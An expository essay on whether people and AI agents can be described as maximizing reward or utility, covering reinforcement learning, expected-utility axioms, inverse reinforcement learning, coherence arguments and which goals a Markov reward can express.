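# Reward maximization as a description of human and AI decision-making

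## What it means to say that an agent maximizes reward

Reward maximization is the idea that an agent, whether a person, an animal or a computer program, acts to get as much as it can of one quantity. Economists mostly call this quantity utility, while neuroscientists and machine learning researchers mostly call it reward. The idea underlies much of economic theory and a branch of AI research. Much of the dispute over it arises because people use the same words to make different claims.

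An engineer who earns $70,000 a year is offered $90,000 by a firm in another city. She turns it down because her father lives nearby and she would hardly see him if she moved. She did not maximize her pay. Someone who says she still maximized her reward could mean any of four things.

### Four claims in one sentence

*As-if maximization* is the claim that her choices fit some assignment of numbers to outcomes, with the highest number always winning, whatever goes on in her head. Evenings with her father simply count for more than $20,000. A single refusal cannot count against this, but a pattern can. Suppose she would keep her present job over the distant one, take the distant one over a third job, and take the third job over her present one, with nothing about her or the jobs having changed. No assignment of numbers fits that circle, because each job would need a higher number than itself.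 (A determined defender can redescribe the outcomes until the circle disappears, at the risk of leaving the claim with no content.)

*Computed maximization* is the claim that the engineer's brain estimated a value for each job and picked the higher. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas uses this claim to distinguish neoclassical economics from neuroeconomics. Neoclassical economists account for a choice as if the chooser maximized an internal value, but they treat that value as a theoretical construct. Neuroeconomists, who study economic choice by measuring brains, hold that the brain really does assign values to the options and uses them as a common currency. A decision made some other way would be evidence against computed maximization. For example, the engineer might have stopped reading the offer at the name of the city because she has a rule about not leaving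 town. Her refusal could still be consistent with some set of values for the two jobs, even though her brain never estimated a value for the offer.

According to the claim of *reward as goal*, she wants the reward itself, which might be the glow after a good evening or whatever signal in her brain functions as reward. Time with her father is a means to it, and she would give up other things to get it. Testing this requires separating the reward from what normally produces it. One could offer her the distant job, with no visits, and a pill that produces the same signal. If she believes the pill works and still refuses the offer, she was aiming at something other than the signal.

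*Shaped by reward* is a claim about her past. Maybe she moved away once, was lonely and came back, or maybe years of pleasant evenings made staying the obvious choice. Past rewards then explain how she came to choose as she does, but they leave open what she wants now and whether she calculates. The claim would be false if she had the tendency before any relevant reward, or if very different histories of reward reliably produced the same tendency. Some behavior does seem to fit that description. Haas mentions automatic responses, such as an animal licking water, which are unlearned and most likely come from a long evolutionary history.

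Natural selection favors organisms that reproduce, but the organisms themselves seek food, drink, sex and company. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) points out that they need not represent reproduction internally as a goal. The parallel with reward is loose, since selection works on populations over generations and reward works on one learner. It still shows that an agent need not want what the process that shaped it selected for.

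### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an *agent* learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action*, and receives a *reward*, a single number that scores what it did. A learning rule uses the reward to change how the agent behaves later. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. In current systems, it is usually a neural network.

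An agent that cared only about the next reward would never prepare for anything. The quantity to maximize is therefore the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counted for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long survey of the field, defines it in this way:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 0.99, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight reason to hurry. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

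The *value function* gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect on average if it starts there and follows a given policy π:

V(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

Reward and value often differ. In Haas's example, drinking coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding has value because it leads to the drinking.

For example, a person can drink instant coffee now for a reward of 6, or she can grind beans, which is noisy and has a reward of −1, and drink better coffee at the next step for a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, instant coffee has a return of 6 and grinding has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the best policy is to grind. With γ = 0.5, the return from grinding drops to −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4, so the best policy is to drink instant coffee. The two options tie at γ = 0.7. Value also depends on the policy. If she would grind the beans but not drink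 the coffee, the value of grinding is −1.

A learner starts without these figures. Suppose its estimate for each action is zero at first. After each action, it moves that action's estimate halfway toward a target, which is the reward it just received plus 0.9 times its current estimate of what comes next. On the first morning, its estimate for grinding falls to −0.5 and its estimate for drinking the good coffee rises to 5. On the second morning, the target for grinding is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, so that estimate rises to 1.5. On the third it reaches about 3.6, and after enough mornings it settles at 8. Researchers call this *temporal-difference learning* because the learner uses a later prediction to correct an earlier one. Haas compares it to lowering Monday's forecast of rain for Saturday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is lower, without waiting for Saturday.

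A learner that always took the action with the highest estimate would never grind coffee a second time. After one try, its estimate is −0.5 for grinding and 0 for instant coffee, so it would switch to instant coffee and stay with it. This learner computes values and picks the highest, and its behavior comes entirely from past reward, but it ends up with a reward of 6 when it could have had 8. Practical algorithms therefore make the agent sometimes try actions that appear worse. Training on reward does not guarantee computed maximization either, since policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly and need not estimate a value for each option.

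### Utility, reward and pleasure

Economists come at maximization from the other end. They begin with an agent's preferences and ask when a set of numbers can represent them. The options include gambles, such as a 30 percent chance of the distant job and a 70 percent chance of the present one. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the four standard conditions, which economists call the axioms of expected utility:

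- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble on A or C to a gamble on B or C at the same odds.

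Completeness is a stronger requirement than it seems, because an agent must be able to compare every pair of options. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and a banana satisfies it, but someone who has no view on how justice compares with mercy does not. Independence has historically met the most suspicion. Bowling and colleagues defend the intuition behind it with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. One pays an apple on heads, the other pays a banana, and both pay chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should want to flip the apple coin, whatever that chance is.

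John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a *utility function*, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent always ranks gambles by their average utility. Their proof also shows how to measure utility. We can assign 100 to the engineer's best outcome, the higher salary in her own city, and 0 to unemployment. If she finds her present job exactly as good as a gamble with an 80 percent chance of the best outcome and a 20 percent chance of unemployment, her present job has a utility of 80. If she finds the distant job exactly as good as the same gamble with a 60 percent chance of the best outcome, it has a utility of 60. A coin flip between the best outcome and the distant job then has an average utility of 80, so she should be indifferent between the flip and her present job. Only the zero point and the size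 of the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

A utility function in this sense summarizes preferences. The engineer does not receive utility, and she need not have any number in mind. Reward, by contrast, is something a learner receives at a particular step, and it affects what the learner does afterward. Murphy notes that choosing a policy with the highest expected return, or sum of rewards, is one instance of maximizing expected utility, with whole courses of events as the outcomes. Converting a utility function into rewards that depend only on what has just happened requires a further condition on the preferences.

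Pleasure is different again. In 2023 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, discussed the matter with Haas at a conference in Toronto. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, reports the distinction they drew: pleasure and pain are biological signals of reward and value, and they often coincide with reward, but they can diverge from it. An athlete puts up with pain in training for the sake of a later achievement. (The two speakers did not agree on exactly how reward and pleasure are related.)

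A researcher designs a machine's reward, but it is less clear where a person's reward comes from. Haas explains that a warm embrace or the taste of an apple arrives as a sensation, which the organism itself has to turn into something that works as reward. Evolved mechanisms may do this for basics such as food and water. For goals such as getting married or going to graduate school, reward may come from how close the person is to a target she has set herself. Haas treats the question as open. It matters for claims about people because a researcher can read a program's reward in its code but has to infer a person's, often from the choices that the reward is supposed to explain.

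### The two boldest claims

In 2004, Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that we can accurately describe "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximizing the expected sum, over time, of a single number that the agent receives. That number is the reward. The hypothesis concerns how to describe goals, so of the four claims it is closest to as-if maximization. Someone could accept the hypothesis and still deny that people calculate values or care about reward as such.

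The AI pioneer John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Bowling and colleagues infer that if this definition is right and every goal amounts to maximizing reward, then fully solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

"Reward is enough", a 2021 article by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, goes further than the reward hypothesis, which is about goals, by making a claim about where abilities come from. Its thesis is that intelligence and the abilities that go with it "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". These abilities include perception, knowledge, social intelligence, language, generalization and imitation. Vamplew and colleagues confirm from the article's definitions that the reward is a single number.

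*Reward is enough* illustrates the reasoning with a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, in a passage that Glukhov (2022) quotes in order to attack it in *Reward is not enough*. To keep the kitchen clean, the robot has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, handle them, and remember where they are. It also has to follow conversation to predict the next mess, and persuade small children to make less of one. Maximizing cleanliness must therefore yield "all these abilities in service of that singular goal". The reward need not be for cleanliness. *Reward is enough* also suggests rewarding the robot for how healthily its user eats, for the user's positive feedback, or for the user's endorphin levels.

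The reward hypothesis is a sweeping claim, and much of its appeal comes from the need to choose when goals conflict. The engineer cares about money, her father and her work, and she still has to decide whether to sign the contract. Weighing everything she cares about on a single scale would explain how she decides. Silver and his co-authors argue that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs between now and later, and attitudes to risk. The axioms add support, since each looks like a modest demand on anyone who knows what they want, and together they guarantee a utility function.

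"Reward is enough" is attractive partly because it replaces separate accounts of perception, language and social skill with a single explanation, that each ability exists because it helps an agent gain reward in a demanding environment. Engineering results add to its appeal. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, Abel and Herrmann (2025) use a reward for a chess program of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, without specifying how to play. Adding small bonuses for captured pieces can change which play is optimal. Haas describes a Go system that learned first from human games and then by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human.

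People have trained animals with rewards and punishments for millennia, as Glukhov grants, and the activity of dopamine neurons closely follows a temporal-difference rule. Vamplew and colleagues reject the idea that a single number is enough for all of intelligence, but even they agree that maximizing one could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and at least the beginnings of language.

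## Whether any behavior can be described as maximizing something

As-if maximization requires only that some assignment of numbers fit an agent's choices. Critics object that such an assignment always exists, so no choice could disprove the claim that an agent maximizes something. They are right if the numbers may depend on anything, but limiting what the numbers may depend on makes the claim testable.

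### A utility function for any agent

In a 2011 paper on how to give AI systems the right values, Daniel Dewey described a way to construct a utility function for any agent. The function assigns a utility of 1 to a complete history of what the agent observes and does if every action in it is the one the agent would in fact take at that point, and 0 to any other history. The agent's own behavior always gets a 1, the highest possible utility, so the agent is a perfect maximizer. This method works equally well for a chess champion and a robot that lies on the floor and twitches.

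A similar trick removes circular preferences. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. A defender of maximization can treat "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as different outcomes. The three outcomes become six, each appearing in only one choice. If the three she picked have a value of 1 and the three she turned down have a value of 0, each of her choices maximizes value.

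The axioms of expected utility don't rule out either move. They constrain how an agent ranks a given set of outcomes, but they don't specify what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories, each can happen only once, so an observer never sees the agent face the same choice twice.

Sometimes it is plainly correct to redescribe seemingly irrational behavior as maximizing something. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, mentions a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back. She ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't tricked her, because she wanted to visit Paris. If utility could depend only on where a person ends up, paying for such a trip would count as irrational.

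Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the recipe against a common argument about advanced AI. The argument starts with the circular preferences above. Someone with those preferences who holds A will pay a penny to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A, which leaves her with what she started with, minus three cents. A highly capable AI system would presumably avoid such losses, so its preferences must be coherent, and it must maximize expected utility. Many readers also concluded that it would pursue goals in the ordinary sense, for example by gathering resources that help with almost any goal.

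Shah argues that the coherence theorems can't show that a system has goals just because it is intelligent. Even the twitching robot maximizes expected utility under Dewey's method, though it isn't pursuing anything. Shah allows that there may be other reasons to expect AI systems with goals, such as people's wish to build them.

### Inferring a reward from behavior

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a branch of machine learning that reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with an agent's policy and looking for a reward that would explain it. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) uses driving to show why this is useful. An engineer writing a self-driving car's reward by hand would have to decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. It may be easier to record human drivers and infer the weights from what they do.

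Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Suppose there are finitely many states, the reward depends only on the state, and we label the actions so that the agent always takes action 1. Its policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R is the list of rewards, one for each state. P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the two actions, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor. The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the agent's policy. The condition therefore means that in every state, the agent's action leads to next states worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to.

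Any behavior maximizes a reward that is zero everywhere, because every state then has a value of zero. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) point out in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this solution is always available but has no practical use, because it makes every other policy optimal too.

For some behaviors, the only reward that meets the condition is one that is identical in every state. Suppose a man paces between his kitchen and his hall all day. He could stay in the kitchen but walks to the hall, so being in the hall must have at least as high a value as being in the kitchen. By the same reasoning, being in the kitchen must have at least as high a value as being in the hall. The two values are therefore equal, which happens only if the two rooms have the same reward. Komanduru and Honorio describe the general class of such cases geometrically.

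The pacing man is a problem because the reward can depend only on the room. If it could also depend on his actions, a reward of 1 for each walk would explain his pacing. That explanation might even be true, if he is pacing for exercise.

Often, many different rewards fit the same behavior. Ng and Russell chose among them by preferring rewards that are small, are nonzero in only a few states, and make the observed action much better than the next best one. These rules are sensible for an engineer, but they don't come from evidence about the agent.

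Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent makes no mistakes. They divide an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's biases and errors. They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, even if an observer knows the entire policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the given policy whatever the reward function is.

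Three unhelpful explanations are always available. Take the engineer who turned down the better-paid job in another city to stay near her father:

- She has no reward at all, and follows a fixed rule that includes refusing the job.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does, and she always takes the most rewarding action. This is Dewey's recipe again.
- She gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever she in fact does, and she always takes the worst action.

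A sensible explanation is that she loves her father's company and chooses fairly well. But her choices fit equally well with the opposite explanation, that she hates his company and reliably picks what she hates.

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, can't separate the two stories about the engineer. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Any correct explanation has to contain enough information to produce the policy, and the three unhelpful ones contain hardly anything else, so they are among the shortest. Changing love to hate and good choices to bad ones adds only a few symbols to the program. The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which a favorite explanation is one character long.

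Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is longer than the unhelpful ones because it must include the exact size of every human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of these people would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

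People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they are likely to make, and that people could not learn these assumptions from observation and a preference for simple explanations alone. Showing from behavior that an agent has a particular reward as its goal also requires assumptions of this kind.

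### The same complaint in economics and philosophy

Economists knew of the difficulty long before AI researchers did. Paul Samuelson granted in 1937 that utility maximization might be compatible with every kind of observable behavior. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, blames much of the later confusion on a failure to distinguish utility from *payoffs*, the explicit rewards, usually money, that an experimenter announces. Experiments have refuted the claim that people maximize payoffs, but Hodgson argues that none can refute the claim that they maximize utility, because nobody can observe utility.

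Some people prefer a guaranteed $10 to a 2 percent chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $20 on average, so they aren't maximizing expected money. A defender of maximization can add a dislike of risky and improbable prospects and say that they are maximizing utility. If someone chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, the defender can point out that the choices took place at different times and split Z into two options, Z₁ and Z₂. Something in the surroundings always changes between one choice and the next, so the defender can always find a difference to appeal to.

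Hodgson argues that utility maximization explains very little because it fits any behavior. Saying that an animal crossed a road to maximize its utility, for example, tells us nothing about the animal or the road. He doesn't call the theory a tautology, because it isn't true by definition in the way that a triangle has three sides. People might in fact be maximizing nothing, even if no evidence could establish that.

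Part of this argument would also rule out testing theories in physics. Physicists never repeat a measurement under exactly the same conditions, but they can still test theories because they commit beforehand to which differences shouldn't matter. An economist could do the same in the $10 example. Suppose utility depends only on money, and winning nothing has a utility of 0. Someone who prefers a certain $10 to a 2 percent chance of $1,000 must assign $1,000 less than 50 times the utility of $10. She must then also prefer a 50 percent chance of $10 to a 1 percent chance of $1,000, because the larger prize is again 50 times less likely. If she chooses the other way, no utility function for money fits her choices. The theory becomes untestable only if its defender responds by adding another variable.

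Adrian Piper argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* that if the principle that people maximize utility covers all action, it is either empty or inconsistent. It is empty if every action confirms it. Appealing to unconscious desires makes this worse. Piper observes that theorists face no firm limits on when they may invoke such a desire, so they can always say that a self-destructive act satisfies a hidden wish.

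Suppose instead that maximizing utility is a real goal that people have. A rational person weighs each of her goals against the alternatives, and she could give one up if it required too much sacrifice. If the principle is universal, she can't give up the goal of maximizing utility. But then she can't rank it above her other goals, as she is supposed to, because ranking it would mean comparing the sacrifices it requires with those the others require. Piper concludes that the principle must apply to only some actions if it is to be both consistent and informative. Buying insurance and investing money are plausible examples.

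An economist can answer that maximizing is how a person trades off her goals, rather than another goal. Piper accepts that an observer may use the principle this way. The answer removes the inconsistency, but the economist still has to name a pattern of trade-offs that would not count as maximizing.

Glukhov applies the complaint to the thesis that reward is enough for intelligence, using two cases in which people seem to act against their interests. The first is innovation. Most of the gains go to the rest of society, and the typical innovator can expect a negligible or even slightly negative reward. A defender of the thesis can count "calling" and "personal fulfillment" as rewards until the total is positive, but Glukhov replies that it is far from obvious why only a small fraction of people should have access to them. The second case is crime. Glukhov argues that typical criminals earn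 little over a lifetime and would do better in legal work, yet crime persists. The defender can explain this without adding a new reward, since criminals may not see the alternatives or may misjudge the risks.

Both cases are evidence against maximizing income. Whether they are also evidence against a broader kind of maximizing depends on whether someone can measure the added factor separately. If a questionnaire could identify people with a calling before they started companies, and those people later put up with low pay for longer than other founders did, a calling would help explain their behavior. It explains nothing if the only evidence for it is that the person founded a company.

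### Restrictions that make the claim testable

The most direct reply to the objection that any behavior can be described as maximizing utility is to restrict what utility may depend on. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved a theorem about what one such restriction rules out. The theorem applies to a record of a buyer's purchases and the prices she faced each time. It gives the exact condition under which the record fits some utility function that depends only on the quantities she buys, stays the same throughout, and increases with the quantity of each good.

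The condition applies to any chain of purchases in which, each time the buyer chose a bundle, she could have afforded the next one instead. When she bought the last bundle, the first must have cost at least as much as she spent on the last. A utility function fits the record if and only if every such chain meets this condition, and the function can even have diminishing returns.

Two purchases are enough to fail. In this example the buyer spends 10 each time on apples and pears:

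| Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Bundle she buys | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | 8 |

On the first occasion, she bought 4 apples and 2 pears. She could have bought 2 apples and 4 pears for 8 and spent the remaining 2 on another apple. Because she turned down 3 apples and 4 pears, the bundle she bought must have at least as much utility as that, and therefore more than 2 apples and 4 pears. On the second occasion, she bought 2 apples and 4 pears, although she could have bought 4 apples and 2 pears for 8 and spent the remaining 2 on another pear. By the same reasoning, 2 apples and 4 pears must have more utility than 4 apples and 2 pears, so each bundle would need a higher number than the other.

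The example refutes only the claim that the buyer maximizes one fixed utility function that depends only on quantities and rises with them. Without the rule that more is better, a function that gives every bundle the same utility would fit her choices. If utility could depend on prices, a taste for luxuries would explain them, because both times she bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive. And if her tastes could change between purchases, she might have come to like apples less.

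Passing such a test may mean little. Someone who picked a point at random on each of these two budget lines would fail only one time in nine. If one budget had been larger than the other at the same prices, nobody could have failed, because no buyer could have afforded the larger purchase on the smaller budget. A good test needs many budget lines that cross, and a comparison with random choice. Economists also measure how badly a buyer fails. In this example, each time she chose a bundle, the other would have cost 80 percent of what she spent, so her choices are consistent with maximizing if we allow her to waste a fifth of her money. Researchers have run such tests on people, controlling the prices and budgets themselves.

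We can also judge a utility function by how well it predicts choices that weren't used to construct it. In the example above, we can make a prediction from the first purchase alone. The buyer chose 4 apples and 2 pears, so if she maximizes a function of the permitted kind, she must buy fewer than 3⅓ pears at the new prices. If she bought 3⅓ or more, she would be choosing a bundle she could have afforded the first time over her original bundle, which now costs less than she has to spend. She bought 4 pears, so the prediction failed. Dewey's recipe can't fail in this way, because it yields no prediction until someone tells us what the agent will do. Researchers who fit utility functions to language models' choices can use the same check by fitting the function to some choices and predicting the rest.

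Others require the utility function to be simple. Dewey's recipe copies the agent's whole policy into the function, so the function is no shorter than a list of everything the agent would do. A reward of 1 for winning at chess takes a few words to write down, and anyone who combines it with the rules and a good search method can predict many of a strong player's moves. A function that condenses behavior this much has captured a real pattern. But simplicity isn't enough, because the simplest function of all gives every outcome the same number and fits any behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof also means we can't rely on simplicity to find out what an imperfect agent wants. Simplicity can still help show that an agent's choices are as orderly as a maximizer's would be.

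Knowing what the agent would do in other circumstances also helps. Suppose someone locks the door between the pacing man's kitchen and hall. If he is pacing for exercise, he will probably walk around the kitchen. If he is keeping an eye on both rooms, he will try to open the door. The test works only if someone has committed to one of these explanations beforehand. Dewey's recipe assigns a utility to every possible history, including those with a locked door, so it would fit whatever the man did.

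Behavior in varied circumstances can reveal a great deal about an agent's reward if we assume a fixed account of how the agent decides. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that choose better actions more often than worse ones, with a known amount of randomness. Behavior under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, then determines the reward up to a constant. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because they allow any planner, while Cao and colleagues recover the reward by assuming a particular one.

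### Pressure toward coherence

Grace accepts that any behavior fits some utility function but denies that this makes coherence arguments irrelevant, because they can make some behavior more likely without making any behavior impossible. An agent may also be internally incoherent even if an observer can find a utility function that fits its actions.

Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. From outside, the two cars look the same, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

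In Grace's example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes that were the point of the upgrade. The assistant may have wanted exactly this series of transactions. But if it prefers saving money and prefers better memberships, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards. In that case, it has a reason to change if it can notice the problem, its makers have a reason to fix it, and a competitor without the flaw will tend to do better.

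Grace expects such corrections to make agents more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one will more likely settle on about 12 than develop a taste for some exact sequence of trades. Its goals stay much the same, and it wastes less effort pursuing them. Grace admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, but hundreds of thousands of years have not been enough to make humans coherent.

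In the comments on Grace's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that nobody has defined these inner preferences well enough to check whether an agent's are coherent. He compared utility to a video game character's health points. Health points are related to real health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver to maximize them would make little progress. Grace's footnote on what counts as a preference describes it in terms of the agent's tendency to favor certain outcomes across many circumstances, and Ngo pointed out that this tendency is also behavior.

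Shah and Grace turned out to mostly agree. If an agent already cares about some outcomes, even weakly and inconsistently, pressure toward coherence can make it pursue them more effectively. Coherence arguments give no reason to think that an intelligent system must care about outcomes. Grace's reply therefore supports a falsifiable prediction about how some agents will change, but not the claim that every agent is already a maximizer.

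### What a maximization claim must specify in advance

Suppose someone claims that the engineer maximizes a combination of salary and time with her father. Almost anything she does could fit this claim unless it is made more specific. It must list what her utility depends on, here her salary and the number of evenings a month she spends with him, and nothing can be added to the list later. It must also state that more of either is better for her and set a period, say a year, during which her tastes stay the same. Finally, it must describe how she decides, including what she knows about each offer and how often she makes mistakes.

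With these in place, her choices can refute the claim. Suppose she turns down $90,000 in the distant city to keep her present job at $70,000, then three months later accepts $85,000 in the same city, with her old job still open to her and just as many evenings with her father at stake. No utility function of the kind specified fits both decisions. One such reversal might be a mistake of the sort the claim allows for, but if she reversed herself more often than it allows, the claim would be false. If she never did, and an observer could use her early decisions to predict later ones better than a simple rule such as "never leave town" would, that would be good evidence that she chooses as if she were maximizing. Showing that her brain calculates these values, or that she wants the reward itself, would still take other evidence.

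## Which goals a single reward number can express

A utility function that can depend on whole histories fits anything an agent does, which raises the worry that such a description is empty. Reward in reinforcement learning is usually far more restricted. At each step, the learner gets a number that depends only on the state it was in, the action it took and perhaps the state that followed, and only the sum of these numbers over time matters. This is called a *Markov reward*, and it is standard partly because fast algorithms exist for it. It raises the opposite worry, that no Markov reward may exist for some sensible goals.

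*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats reward as a notation whose meaning is a ranking of policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward doesn't change the meaning, because the ranking stays the same. We can then ask which rankings this notation can express.

### The conditions for the reward hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues set out to settle Sutton's reward hypothesis, that all goals amount to maximizing the expected sum of a reward. They treat a goal as preferences over histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles on histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point onward, the agent always prefers the histories the first policy tends to produce. The hypothesis holds for a goal if some reward and discount factor rank all policies in the same order as the goal does. The discount factor may vary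 with what has just happened, so the result covers tasks that end and tasks that go on forever.

The four expected utility axioms guarantee a utility function over histories. If reward could depend on the whole history, nothing more would be necessary, because the reward for each step could be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. In terms of utilities, for any step t and any two continuations A and B,

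u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Here γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t. Putting t first may shrink the difference between A and B but can't change it in any other way.

Suppose t is an hour's wait, A is a concert, B is a walk, and γ(t) is 1. In one coin flip, the agent gets the wait and then the concert on heads, or the walk immediately on tails. In another, she gets the wait and then the walk on heads, or the concert immediately on tails. Both flips give an even chance of each outing and an even chance of the wait. The axiom requires her to be indifferent between the flips, so she can't mind which outing the wait delays, even if she much prefers the concert.

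Because γ(t) can't be negative, an earlier step can't reverse the ranking of what follows. When histories record only meals, someone who wants pizza for dinner after a pasta lunch and pasta after a pizza lunch violates the axiom.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward r such that, for every step t and every history h that could follow it,

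u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The utility of a history is thus the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. The proof in this direction takes B to be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and defines r(t) as the utility of t alone. The preferences determine the discount factor and, except for the size of the unit, the rewards.

The paper calls this result neither an affirmation nor a refutation of the hypothesis, because it identifies which goals a Markov reward can express without establishing that all goals are among them. If a legitimate goal can violate one of the axioms, the hypothesis is false. The result also depends on the rule for deriving preferences over policies from preferences over histories, and Abel and Ho note that the rule used here is one of several options.

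Bowling and colleagues also set aside the evidence that people choose irrationally, arguing that someone can pursue a rational goal badly. That is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test on people. If their choices don't count as evidence, we need another way to find out whether their goals satisfy the axioms.

### A goal with no Markov reward

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes very small tasks that no Markov reward expresses. In one, an agent must take a different action in each of two states. The same is true of the reverse task, in which the agent must take the same action in both. Suppose a delivery robot goes back and forth between corridors A and B and can keep left or right in each. The robot's state is the corridor it is in. Its designer doesn't mind which side it uses, as long as it uses the same side in both corridors.

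There are four possible rewards: a_L and a_R for keeping left and right in corridor A, and b_L and b_R for the same actions in corridor B. Leaving out discounting, the robot's four policies earn these totals on each round trip:

| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Left in both | a_L + b_L |
| Right in both | a_R + b_R |
| Left in A, right in B | a_L + b_R |
| Right in A, left in B | a_R + b_L |

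The totals for the two consistent policies add up to the same number as the totals for the two mixed ones, because each sum includes all four rewards once. If both consistent policies are optimal, they have the same total, M. The totals for the mixed policies then add up to 2M, and neither can exceed M, so each must equal M. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too. Discounting doesn't change this, since it only scales the rewards in one corridor relative to the other.

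The designer could settle for a reward of 1 when the robot keeps left and 0 when it keeps right. The robot would then keep left in both corridors, which is acceptable. But if something blocked the left side of corridor A, the robot would keep right in A and left in B, which is what the designer wanted to avoid.

Such failures also occur in randomly generated cases. Abel and colleagues wrote an algorithm that takes a set of acceptable policies and finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on batches of 200 random sets, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every batch, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

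### Adding memory

The corridor task violates the fifth axiom because the better side in corridor B is whichever side the robot kept to in A. Adding the last side used to the robot's state solves the problem, with a reward of 1 for using that side again and 0 for switching. The first move has a reward of 0 either way. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always keeps to one side has a return of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which is 9, and a robot that switches every time has a return of 0. With this reward, if something blocks the left side of corridor A, the best policy is to keep right in both corridors.

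Engineers do this systematically with *reward machines*, small automata that track progress through a task. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) uses one for a robot that sees a picture of a grid. The picture shows the robot's location but not which items it has already visited, so the automaton records the visits.

Adding memory to the state lets the description fit more behavior, so it tells us less about what the robot will do. With one remembered side, plenty of behavior still doesn't fit. For example, a robot that changed sides after every third corridor would sometimes switch and sometimes not switch in the same state, so it could be maximizing only if switching made no difference to its return. But there is no natural limit on how much memory to add, and if the state includes the whole history, Dewey's recipe fits any behavior again. An observer who claims that the robot maximizes a reward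 therefore has to say beforehand what the state includes.

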